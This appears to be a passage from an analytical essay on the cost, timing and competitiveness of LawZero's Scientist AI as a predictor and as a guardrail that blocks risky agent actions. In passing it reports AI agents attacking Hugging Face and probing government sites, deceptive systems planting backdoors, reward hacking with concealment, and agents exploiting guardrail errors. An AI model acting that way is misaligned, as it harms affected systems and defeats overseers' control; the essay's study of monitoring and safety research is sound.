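For 16 sets of 8 statements, at 30 tokens per statement, the Explainer writes 16 × 8 × 30 = 3,840 tokens and the Predictor makes 128 evaluations. LawZero has no model for sale, so we use the rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) gives as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. At those rates, writing the statements costs 3.8 cents. If each evaluation reads 500 tokens, including the question, some background and the earlier statements, the 128 evaluations cost another 12.8 cents. The total is about 17 cents, compared with a tenth of a cent for a direct answer.

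The formula leaves out the cost of the Explainer reading the question and the Predictor answering it after evaluating the statements, each of which happens once per set. Together these add less than a fifth. Caching saves more than that, because GPT-6 Sol's price for text it has recently read is only a tenth of the normal price. If 400 of the 500 tokens are the same in every evaluation, the cost falls from 17 cents to about 7. The highest rates in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on data tasks, are $10 and $50 per million tokens. At those rates, an uncached answer would cost 83 cents.

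Most of the cost of a frontier reasoning model's answer also comes from intermediate text. At GPT-6 Sol's rates, the 17 cents that the Predictor's averaged answer costs would buy about 16,500 tokens of reasoning. The averaged answer would cost about three times as much as the model's if the model needed 5,000 tokens for a hard question, and a third as much if it needed 50,000. Published figures rarely show which case is typical. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, ask evaluators to publish token counts and prices along with scores.

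The averaged answer might arrive sooner for the same money, because the 16 sets can run in parallel and each contains only 240 written tokens. A reasoning model has to write its 16,500 tokens one after another.

### A hundred times the cost for ten times the precision

Different sets of statements usually lead to somewhat different answers. If the answers vary between sets with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of sets. Sampling noise adds the square of this standard error to the expected Brier score.

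| Sets | Standard error | Added to Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 cent |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 17 cents |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | $1.04 |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | $17 |

Going from 16 sets to 1,600 makes the answer ten times as precise and costs a hundred times as much. For most scientific questions this would be a waste of money, because the Brier score would improve by less than 0.0025, and even a test with 1,760 forecasts cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.01.

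Averaging over more sets removes only the noise. If every set misjudges the question in the same direction, the average converges to a wrong number. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that a Scientist AI becomes safer and more accurate with more computing power. Their argument is about training, so it doesn't justify drawing more samples from a Predictor that is still far from the posterior.

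The system can reduce noise with less computation than adding sets would take. In the earlier example of the proof sketch, drawing "works" or "doesn't work" at random means each set gives either 0.95 or 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 250 sets. The Predictor could instead evaluate the conjecture under both possibilities and weight the results by their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. This takes three evaluations and gives 0.69 with no sampling noise. Eight statements have 256 combinations of true and false, so this is practical only for the one or two statements that matter most.

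A better Explainer also reduces the number of sets needed. If more relevant statements lower the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1, a quarter as many sets give the same precision. However, an Explainer that proposes the same statements every time would also reduce the variation, while missing other explanations, so using fewer sets is an improvement only if the Brier score doesn't get worse.

The largest saving would come from training the network to give the averaged answer directly. LawZero could generate averaged answers to ten million questions, for about $1.7 million at 17 cents each, and train the Predictor to reproduce them in one pass. This would pay for itself after roughly another ten million questions. LawZero hasn't shown that this works. Even if it does, users would no longer get the latent statements as an explanation of the answer, and the network might reproduce the average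 well only on questions like those it was trained on. Prior-fitted networks, which also answer in one pass, have the same weakness.

### Frontier prices won't stand still

Frontier prices will have changed by the time anyone can buy answers from a full-scale Predictor. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often generate more tokens per answer, so a lower price per token doesn't always mean a cheaper answer.

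Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

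The price of computation can fall while the best score becomes more expensive. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much as before. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the best models use so much computation partly because harder tasks often take more steps and reinforcement learning teaches models to make good use of longer outputs. The Scientist AI will also need more computation for harder questions if they require longer chains of latent statements.

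More recent estimates show a slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Almost all of the fall came when new models entered the market, and the price did not fall between January and July 2026. The data don't establish any decline in the price per completed task, but this is only weak evidence that the price was stable, because Zhu had to apply token counts measured in summer 2026 to earlier months. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023, but says the new data can't test it.

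The disagreement over how fast frontier prices are falling matters a lot for LawZero. Suppose a Predictor could match a frontier model's price today, but took two years to reach users and got no cheaper. Its answers would then cost 2.8 times as much as the frontier model's if frontier prices fell 40% a year, or 25 times as much if they fell fivefold a year.

In practice, the Predictor would become cheaper too. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 30% annual fall in cost to better hardware, a further threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and some of the rest to competition between sellers. LawZero would get the cheaper chips automatically. If it could also use all the algorithmic improvements, its costs would fall more than fourfold a year, almost keeping up with a fivefold decline. It is unknown how many of those improvements would work with the Predictor's objective.

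### What buyers are paying for

A low price per token doesn't always mean a low cost per result. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing scientific work, prices one model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, costs about $1.20 and $4.20. Yet the first model cost at most $0.69 per task, and GLM-5.3 cost $0.58. The first model also scored higher, at about 78 out of 100 compared with 70, so the two cost almost the same per point, at 0.88 and 0.83 cents.

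Even price per correct answer is an incomplete measure for the Predictor, because users also need to know which answers to trust. Suppose an expert charges $50 to check an answer. One system charges 5 cents per answer and gives every answer the same confidence, so the user checks them all and pays $50.05 per question. Another charges 17 cents and gives 60% of its answers near-certain confidence. If those answers are reliable, the user checks only the other 40% and pays an average of $20.17 per question, less than half the first system's total.

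Systems should be compared on the price of a correct, calibrated answer. To measure it, testers can fix a Brier score and find the cheapest setting at which each system reaches it. They should let the frontier model reason briefly or at length, answer several times, and have its probabilities recalibrated. They shouldn't assume that its most expensive setting is its best. In agentic coding, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use varied widely, even between runs, and that using more tokens didn't lead to higher success rates.

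Some buyers could accept a price several times that of a frontier model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks they complete half the time, so a system three times as expensive would still cost only about 9% as much. A laboratory choosing which compound to synthesise would probably pay that for better probabilities, but a company answering millions of routine questions might not.

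### Checking every action

Guardrails leave much less room for expensive answers, because a single task can involve dozens of checks. By the rule described earlier, the scaffold blocks an action when

logit Q(H | act) − logit Q(H | abstain) ≥ α

Here H is the designated harm, logit means log-odds, and α is the chosen margin. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old files. The Predictor gives harm a probability of 0.1% if the files stay and 0.3% if the agent deletes them. The log-odds are −6.91 and −5.81, a difference of 1.10. This exceeds a margin of 1, so the scaffold blocks the deletion. If the second probability were 0.2%, the difference would be 0.69 and the scaffold would allow the deletion.

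The guardrail thus has to distinguish a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.3%, and the cost depends on how the risk is spread across the sets. If each set gives a risk near 0.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, 16 sets bring the standard error down to 0.05 points. But suppose the deletion is harmful only if the files are the sole copy of a company's accounts, which has a probability of 0.3%. If the system draws that statement as true or false at random, about 997 sets in 1,000 will show no risk. Reaching the same standard error would then take about 12,000 sets and cost roughly $125. Evaluating the risk both with the statement true and with it false would again solve the problem cheaply, provided the Explainer had proposed the statement.

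The scaffold can further reduce the number of sets it needs by using the same ones for both halves of the comparison. Bengio and colleagues require that releasing a prediction change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future. If the same holds for an agent's actions, a statement about what the files contain now has the same probability in both halves. If the two harm estimates have a correlation of 0.9 across sets, using the same sets cuts the number needed by a factor of ten.

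An agent's actions make sense only in context, so each evaluation is longer. Suppose a guardrail priced like GPT-6 Sol checks 40 actions, reading 10,000 cached tokens and 100 new ones each time. *Same Context, Different Agents* found that GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task without a guardrail.

| How the guardrail checks 40 actions | Cost of checks | Added to the $8.46 task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | $0.18 | 2% |
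| Direct answers, then 16 sets for 2 doubtful actions | $0.96 | 11% |
| 16 sets for every action | $16 | 185% |

The safety of the middle option depends on the direct answers picking out the right two actions. A harmful action that the direct answer rates as safe would never reach the more careful check. Sending some randomly chosen actions to that check as well would catch only a few of these mistakes.

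The percentages also depend on the agent. The cheapest model that *Same Context, Different Agents* singles out, a version of GLM, cost 5.5 cents per run. Even the direct checks would cost three times that, so a cheap agent would need a guardrail that is equally cheap to run.

Small risks can also add up over a long task. If ten actions each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.9, a margin of 1 would allow all ten. But if the increases added together, the chance of harm would rise from 0.1% to 89%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a deployment of limited length could divide a total risk budget among its releases. Dividing a budget of 1 equally among 100 actions leaves 0.01 for each. Measuring risk a hundred times more finely by random sampling would take 10,000 times as many sets, which would be too expensive. Such a strict budget would be practical only if the Predictor's direct answers were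 that precise, or if the Explainer reliably proposed the few statements that mattered.

Blocking an action can also be unsafe. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Bengio and colleagues say that agents need a conservative default action for such cases, and that the margin needs a separate analysis when doing nothing is risky. The guardrail would then have to estimate the harm from the default too, which adds computation to each check.

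### How many sets, and at what price

A prototype can show how many sets an answer needs long before anyone knows the price at scale. The testers could use 5,000 private true-or-false statements and compare the Brier scores of direct answers and of averages over 16 and 256 sets. A reasonable threshold has three parts:

- The average over 16 sets comes within 0.005 of the score for 256 sets.
- It beats the direct answer by at least 0.01.
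- It is at least as good as the score of an ordinary language model of the same size, trained on the same data, that spends the same chip time on reasoning.

With a standard deviation of 0.2 between sets, the gap in the first condition would be about 0.002. With 0.3, it would be slightly above 0.005 and the Predictor would fail. The second condition excludes an Explainer that passes the first by always writing the same useless statements. The third uses chip time because, as Zhu warns, subsidies and strategic pricing may put list prices far from cost. At GPT-6 Sol's rates, the whole set of averages would cost about $13,000.

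For a full-scale Predictor, the thresholds should be based on price. On scientific questions, it should cost no more than three times as much as the cheapest frontier system with the same Brier score. As a guardrail, it should add no more than 20% to the cost of running the agent, at a margin strict enough to be useful. One way to judge these limits is by how long frontier prices would take to fall enough to offset the extra cost. At Zhu's rate, this would take about four months for a 20% surcharge and about two years for a threefold price. At the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, it would take only eight months for the threefold price.

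LawZero could run the prototype test within weeks of fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning distorts this result less than most others, because the model's inherited knowledge would improve its direct answers as well as its averages, and so wouldn't by itself make the averages better. But the choice of questions could distort the result. If the questions are too easy, the direct answers leave no room for improvement. If they all resemble the Explainer's training data, 16 sets may look sufficient when harder questions need hundreds.

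As a guess, a prototype might have a 70% chance of passing if the design will become competitive and a 40% chance if it will not. A pass would then raise a 20% estimate that the design will become competitive to 30%, and a failure would lower it to 11%. The evidence is modest because engineers can often reduce the compute a working method needs, and because results from a small model may not carry over to a large one. Repeating the test at several sizes would help with the second problem. If a model with 1 billion weights needed 64 sets and one with 10 billion needed 16, the larger model's better judgment would offset part of the extra compute it uses per evaluation. If both needed 64, the compute for an averaged answer would grow in proportion to the size of the network. LawZero would know this before anyone paid for a full-scale training run.

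## Which signposts come early enough to act on

The six signposts could appear at very different times, and the strongest evidence tends to come last. If funders have to choose in 2028, a quick test of a small model in 2027 may help them more than a thorough test of a large one in 2030.

### The timing condition

A signpost is useful only if people can see it, decide what to do and build something before they need it:

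date measured + time to decide + time to build < date needed

Suppose a result in mid-2027 persuades several governments to pay for a full-scale Predictor. If they take six months to agree, and training and testing take another eighteen, they will have the Predictor in mid-2029. That is too late if automated AI research arrives in 2028, but early enough if it arrives in the 2030s or later.

The start of automated AI research is a sensible deadline because Bengio is especially worried about it. He told 80,000 Hours that companies should not let an untrusted AI system design the next generation, since a deceptive system could plant backdoors in code too complicated for people to read. If a guardrail arrived after that point, it would be checking agents that earlier systems may already have tampered with.

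The time to decide is probably the easiest to shorten. Before the test, a government could sign a contract promising the money if the Predictor passes a registered threshold. If that cut the decision to one month, the Predictor would arrive in early 2029. Reserving chips in advance might also cut the building time to a year, which would bring the date forward to the summer of 2028. The government would lose its reservation fee if the Predictor failed.

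Smaller decisions need less time. A company might take three months to decide on a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model, and another six months to finish it and connect it to its agents. The same mid-2027 result would then lead to a working guardrail around March 2028. A law that relied on the design would probably take longer than either, because legislators would want to see a full-scale system first.

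### When the system might be needed

Estimates of the deadline differ by more than twenty years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. That date is a company's goal rather than a neutral forecast, though OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it reached its previous goal, an "automated research intern", in September 2026.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete in half of their attempts doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, measured at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If the true figure was 16 hours in March and the doubling continues at this rate,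 systems will reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, between July and October 2028. This extrapolation is fragile because it starts from a lower bound and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Metaculus's July 2026 estimates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, its median expert expects it in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding, since the system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

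The table works backward from each date, allowing 24 months for a full-scale Predictor and 9 for a fine-tuned guardrail.

| Source of the date | Date needed | Last useful result for a full-scale Predictor | Last useful result for a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | March 2028 | March 2026 | June 2027 |
| Year-long tasks, if the trend holds | July to October 2028 | July to October 2026 | October 2027 to January 2028 |
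| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | October 2030 | January 2032 |
| Superforecasters' median | 2047 | 2045 | 2046 |
| Experts' median | 2050 | 2048 | 2049 |

These dates refer to different things, and none is exactly the date on which the world will need a Scientist AI. But if the need arises in 2028, it is already too late for any signpost to help with the decision about a full-scale Predictor. A guardrail could still be ready in time if its tests finish in 2027.

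Opinion has moved toward earlier dates since October 2026. *AI #190*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi from that month, says that timelines to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, keep getting shorter. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio said he now expects things to go wrong earlier than he did before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither source gives a year, so both are weak evidence for any particular date.

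Some evidence also points to a slower arrival. In a 2026 experiment, frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. A system that excels at engineering might speed up AI research a great deal without automating it.

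### The six signposts side by side

LawZero's plans limit how early the tests can start. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The earliest dates below assume that it keeps to this schedule and that a full-scale training run follows a successful result in mid-2027.

All the dates and diagnostic values are estimates. The first number under diagnostic value is how many times more likely a pass is if the design will become competitive than if it will not. The second is how many times more likely a miss is if the design will not become competitive than if it will. Three signposts have two rows because an early version of the test gives much weaker evidence of success than a later one.

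| Signpost | Smallest system that can show it | Earliest date | Diagnostic value (pass / miss) | Ease of gaming | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses: matching known posteriors | Trained from scratch, under 1 billion weights | Early 2027 | 1.4 / 6 | Hard | Whether to continue the research |
| Cost of an answer | Fine-tuned, about 10 billion weights | Mid-2027 | 1.8 / 2 | Moderate, by choosing easy questions | Use as a guardrail |
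| Accuracy and calibration, early version | Fine-tuned large model | Mid-2027 | 1.3 / 2 | Easy, through inherited knowledge | Trial as a guardrail |
| Truth against talk | Trained from scratch, 1 to 10 billion weights | Late 2027 | 4 / 2.1 | Moderate, through hindsight in the labels | More research money, then a large run |
| Capability per unit of compute | Trained from scratch at several sizes, up to about 9 billion weights | Late 2027 | 3.3 / 1.7 | Moderate, through uneven tuning | A large training run |
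| Hypotheses: finding rival explanations | Fine-tuned, with a working Explainer | Late 2027 | 3 / 2 | Moderate, through the choice of cases | More research money |
| Predicting experiments, one field | Fine-tuned large model | Late 2027 | 1.7 / 1.4 | Moderate, through special data | Use in that field |
| Accuracy and calibration, full version | Full-scale, trained from scratch | Mid-2029 | 7 / 3 | Hard | A policy that relies on the design |
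| Predicting experiments, several fields | Full-scale, trained from scratch | Late 2029 | 8 / 1.6 | Hard | A policy that relies on the design |

The two most informative test passes come only after someone has paid for a full-scale model, so they can't inform the decision to fund it. Of the tests that could finish in 2027, the one with the most diagnostic value is whether the model can separate what is true from what people say.

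LawZero should run the test with known posteriors first, because it needs few resources and a failure would be strong evidence against the design. LawZero could then run the truth-against-talk test and the compute test at the same time. If the results were independent, passing both would raise an estimated 20% chance of success to 77%. The results probably won't be independent. If a Predictor that had passed the truth-against-talk test were only twice as likely to pass the compute test when the design was going to succeed as when it was going to fail, the estimate would rise to 67%.

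Money is no longer the main obstacle to these small tests. Bengio writes in an October 2026 letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), that the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. He says LawZero lacks time and people.

How much evidence a funder needs also depends on the deadline. Suppose a full-scale run costs $3 billion, and a government would value a competitive Predictor at $20 billion if it arrived in time and at nothing if it came late. If the government thinks the design has a 20% chance of working and a 60% chance of being on time, the run's expected value is 0.2 × 0.6 × 20 = $2.4 billion, less than its cost. Passing the truth against talk test would raise the chance that the design works to 50% and the run's expected value to $6 billion.

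A government with shorter timelines might give the Predictor a 30% chance of being ready in time. The same pass would then raise the value only to $3 billion, which just covers the cost. Two funders who agree about the science may therefore disagree about whether to fund the work. This calculation counts a late Predictor as worthless, which is too harsh, since it could still help chemists and doctors.

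### Catching up with a moving frontier

The Predictor also has to catch up with systems that keep improving. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, and the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. To close a gap, a developer must match this growth and gain something extra:

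points needed per year = frontier's gain per year + gap / years allowed

If the Predictor starts 30 points behind and has two years to catch up, it must gain 14.5 + 30/2 = 29.5 points a year, about twice the frontier's pace. With three years, it must gain 24.5 points a year. A score of 137 would put it between GPT-4, which scored 125.8 on its release in March 2023, and o1, which scored 142.3 in December 2024.

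If LawZero instead aimed for Astra's 167 and gained 15 points a year, it would get there in September 2028. By then, the frontier would be at about 196, almost 30 points ahead of the Predictor. Bengio argues that the Scientist AI can use new network architectures as soon as others invent them, which is a reason to expect it to keep pace. But to catch up, it would need an advantage that the frontier companies don't share, such as a training objective that lets it learn more from the same data.

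The index is most relevant to replacing frontier agents, since many benchmarks test abilities that a Predictor doesn't need. A guardrail has to keep up with agents' ability to cause harm that is hard to foresee, and that ability may grow faster or slower than the index.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated. A target of 50% would have been about ten times the best score at launch, but a Predictor that reached it fourteen months later would have solved about half as many problems as Astra.

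Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%. On September 3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A comparison therefore has to run both systems with the same software and use the best frontier model available on the day of the test.

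A relative threshold stops working once a benchmark is saturated. If the frontier model scores 98% and the Predictor scores 97%, they may be equally good, or the frontier model may be far better at harder problems that the benchmark doesn't contain. Testers should write harder questions well before the best score gets that high.

The small-scale tests largely avoid this problem because they compare the Predictor with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. A 2027 result on telling what is true from what people say would still be valid in 2029, though it might matter less if frontier companies had found another way to get the same benefit.

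### Results that come late by nature

Some of the most persuasive results would come too late to inform a decision about whether to invest. For example, a system can match frontier models on benchmarks covering dozens of subjects only if someone has already trained it at a similar scale.

Commercial adoption also comes late, and it can mislead because companies might install a weak guardrail to please regulators or ignore a good one. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that companies would already be investing in the design if it were more capable. Bengio replied that they hadn't yet seen the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to the current approach. He published the mathematics in July 2026, so the first reason becomes less convincing as time passes.

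Wiblin also pointed out that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to the Scientist AI would fall behind if the bet failed, while a company that was already losing might see it as a chance to overtake the others. Adoption by a struggling company would therefore be weaker evidence that the design is competitive than adoption by a leader.

A shadow trial would give similar evidence earlier. The guardrail would watch a company's real agents and record which actions it would have blocked. After a month, reviewers could compare its decisions with those of the company's own monitor. If the guardrail flagged harmful actions that the monitor missed, and few harmless ones, the company would have a reason to install it before anyone had built a full-scale Predictor.

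Confirmed discoveries take the longest. A Predictor might give a high probability to an unpopular theory years before researchers accept it. After Marshall and Warren's work on stomach ulcers, most doctors took about a decade to change their treatment. A discovery would also be hard to credit to the Predictor's design, because scientists would have helped choose the question and run the experiments, and a frontier system might have proposed the same idea if asked.

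### Early signs of failure

A few negative results would be strong evidence against the design, even if they came from small models. One is a worse scaling slope, such as a compute multiplier that rises from 2 to 4 to 8 as the models grow.

Another signpost is a failure to beat the prompted control, an ordinary language model that testers ask to separate claims from facts. If a Predictor with several billion weights does no better than this control on beliefs that later turned out to be wrong, the new objective has not delivered its main promised benefit. A tie with the second control, which is trained on the contextualized records, would be almost as bad.

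If the model failed both the truth and compute tests, an estimate of 20% would fall to about 6%, assuming the two results were independent. A first attempt can fail because of bad settings or software errors, so its failure should lower the estimate somewhat less. LawZero could limit this excuse by promising in advance, for example, to publish the results after two rounds of tuning, whatever they show.

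The absence of a published result is also evidence. Suppose LawZero has an 80% chance of publishing a head-to-head result by the end of 2027 if the design will become competitive, and a 50% chance if it will not. If 2028 begins without such a result, someone who gave the design a 20% chance of becoming competitive should lower that to 0.04 / 0.44, or about 9%. These numbers are guesses, but projects that are going well usually have more to show, and a missed date also leaves less time for the design to become competitive.

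The design could also fail on safety. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem depends on dangerous Predictors being rare among those with about the same training loss. To look for evidence against this assumption, they suggest training many networks from different random starting points and grouping them by loss. Red-teamers, people who try to make a system behave badly, would then search each group for dangerous networks. If they found many in one group, the assumption would be false.

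Testing a sample of trained networks could refute the claim that dangerous ones are extremely rare, but finding none would prove very little. Only a structural argument can support the claim. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that these numbers are only illustrative. By contrast, finding no dangerous network among 300 would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% are dangerous.

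A refutation would matter for competitiveness too, because without the safety argument the Predictor would have to win on accuracy or price.

### Testing the charge that it will come too late

In his summary of his April 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin reports the critics' charge that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier capabilities advance so fast and cost so much to match. When LawZero launched in June 2025, TIME compared its starting funds with the roughly $200 billion that tech giants had spent on AI the year before. The new government money is more than six times LawZero's starting funds, but only about 0.1% of that $200 billion.

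Bengio's first reply is that LawZero can reuse existing data, network architectures and training methods, so the work won't take a decade. He compares the new training to ordinary pretraining, which already works very well. This is a good answer to the objection that the Scientist AI requires a completely new technology, but a weaker one to the objection about cost, because a full-scale run still needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. Contextualization and the training objective are also new and unproven. The comparison of compute would test this reply directly, possibly in 2027.

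He also says the work can proceed in steps. LawZero wants to start with a rough system that may not satisfy the theorems' conditions and add stronger guarantees if there is time, an approach he calls an "anytime answer". An early guardrail could reduce the risk from other companies' agents while LawZero builds something better. This reply fits the timing condition better than his others because a fine-tuned guardrail could be ready by March 2028 on the schedule above.

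LawZero's planned first step, a guardrail added to somebody else's agent, has a weakness. Bengio calls a fully adversarial contest between an agent and its guardrail hopeless. His solution is to train the two together, so that training never rewards the agent for exploiting the guardrail's errors. LawZero can't do that with an agent it doesn't train. A company could reduce the problem by never training its agent on the guardrail's decisions, but LawZero would have to trust it to do so.

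Companies must also be willing to install the guardrail. Wiblin worried that they are moving too fast to notice even very good results. Bengio shared this concern and thinks the best remedies are stronger evidence and more public pressure. A shadow trial would take few resources and would show whether any company is interested.

His third reply is that the stakes justify trying. He considers even a 1% chance of everyone dying unacceptable, and thinks it would be foolish to rely entirely on patching current systems. Wiblin answered, using the reasoning of many safety researchers, that if patching can cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, a perfect solution could then remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio said the two approaches aren't mutually exclusive, and that his would cost a fraction of what companies spend.

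Bengio is right that the research is worth funding. Suppose spending $200 million makes it 2 percentage points more likely that the last 10 points of risk are removed. The risk then falls by 0.2 points on average, which is a bargain if the danger is nearly as large as he thinks. But high stakes don't make the design arrive sooner, and they also raise the value of everything else that might reduce the risk. The scarcest resource may be people. In his October letter, Bengio urges researchers who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies, and those who join LawZero will no longer be improving the safeguards on systems in use today. That loss is greater if the deadline is 2028, because LawZero then has little time to turn their work into something useful.

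The fourth reply is that an agentic version may follow, which answers the objection that customers want agents. But the agent would come even later than the Predictor. If a full-scale Predictor existed in mid-2029 and the agent took two more years, the agent would arrive in mid-2031, before Metaculus's date of October 2032 but too late for anything that happens in 2028. The reply therefore doesn't help answer critics who expect short timelines, though it makes the design more attractive if timelines are long.

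Bengio seems to accept part of this criticism. He told CBS News that LawZero has shifted its research toward shorter-term goals that could have an impact sooner. It now wants to show that a different kind of training can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats to earn its reward and tries to hide it. The shift is sensible if time is short, but it may delay the signposts. A model that cheats less is safer but may still contain much less knowledge than a frontier model, so showing this would add little evidence about whether the Scientist AI can compete.

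### Whether a pause would help

A pause in frontier training could move the deadline back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning in August 2026, during which its largest planned training run was also on hold. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company had paused training again and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

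A two-week pause would hold frontier systems back by about 0.6 points on Epoch AI's index, even if it stopped all progress. A six-month pause by every company would hold them back by about 7 points and might move OpenAI's target from March to September 2028. The full-scale Predictor in the first example would still be nine months late, so a pause would have to last about fifteen months to make up the whole difference.

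The real gain would probably be smaller. When one company pauses, its competitors can continue. Researchers can also improve their algorithms without large training runs, and companies can collect more chips, so progress may be unusually fast once training resumes.

A pause could help more by shortening the time a company takes to decide whether to try a new guardrail. A company that can't resume training until it has better safeguards has a strong reason to test one immediately. LawZero had no product to offer in the summer of 2026. But if a similar pause happened in late 2027, after a prototype had passed its tests, the company might agree to a trial within weeks.

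The terms of the pause would also matter. Bengio told CBS News that the need for a pause is most urgent for the computing resources used to train the next generation of models. A universal limit on training compute would also stop a full-scale Scientist AI, unless the governments that set the limit exempted it. The small tests planned for 2027 would almost certainly fall below any such limit, so LawZero could use the extra months to finish them.
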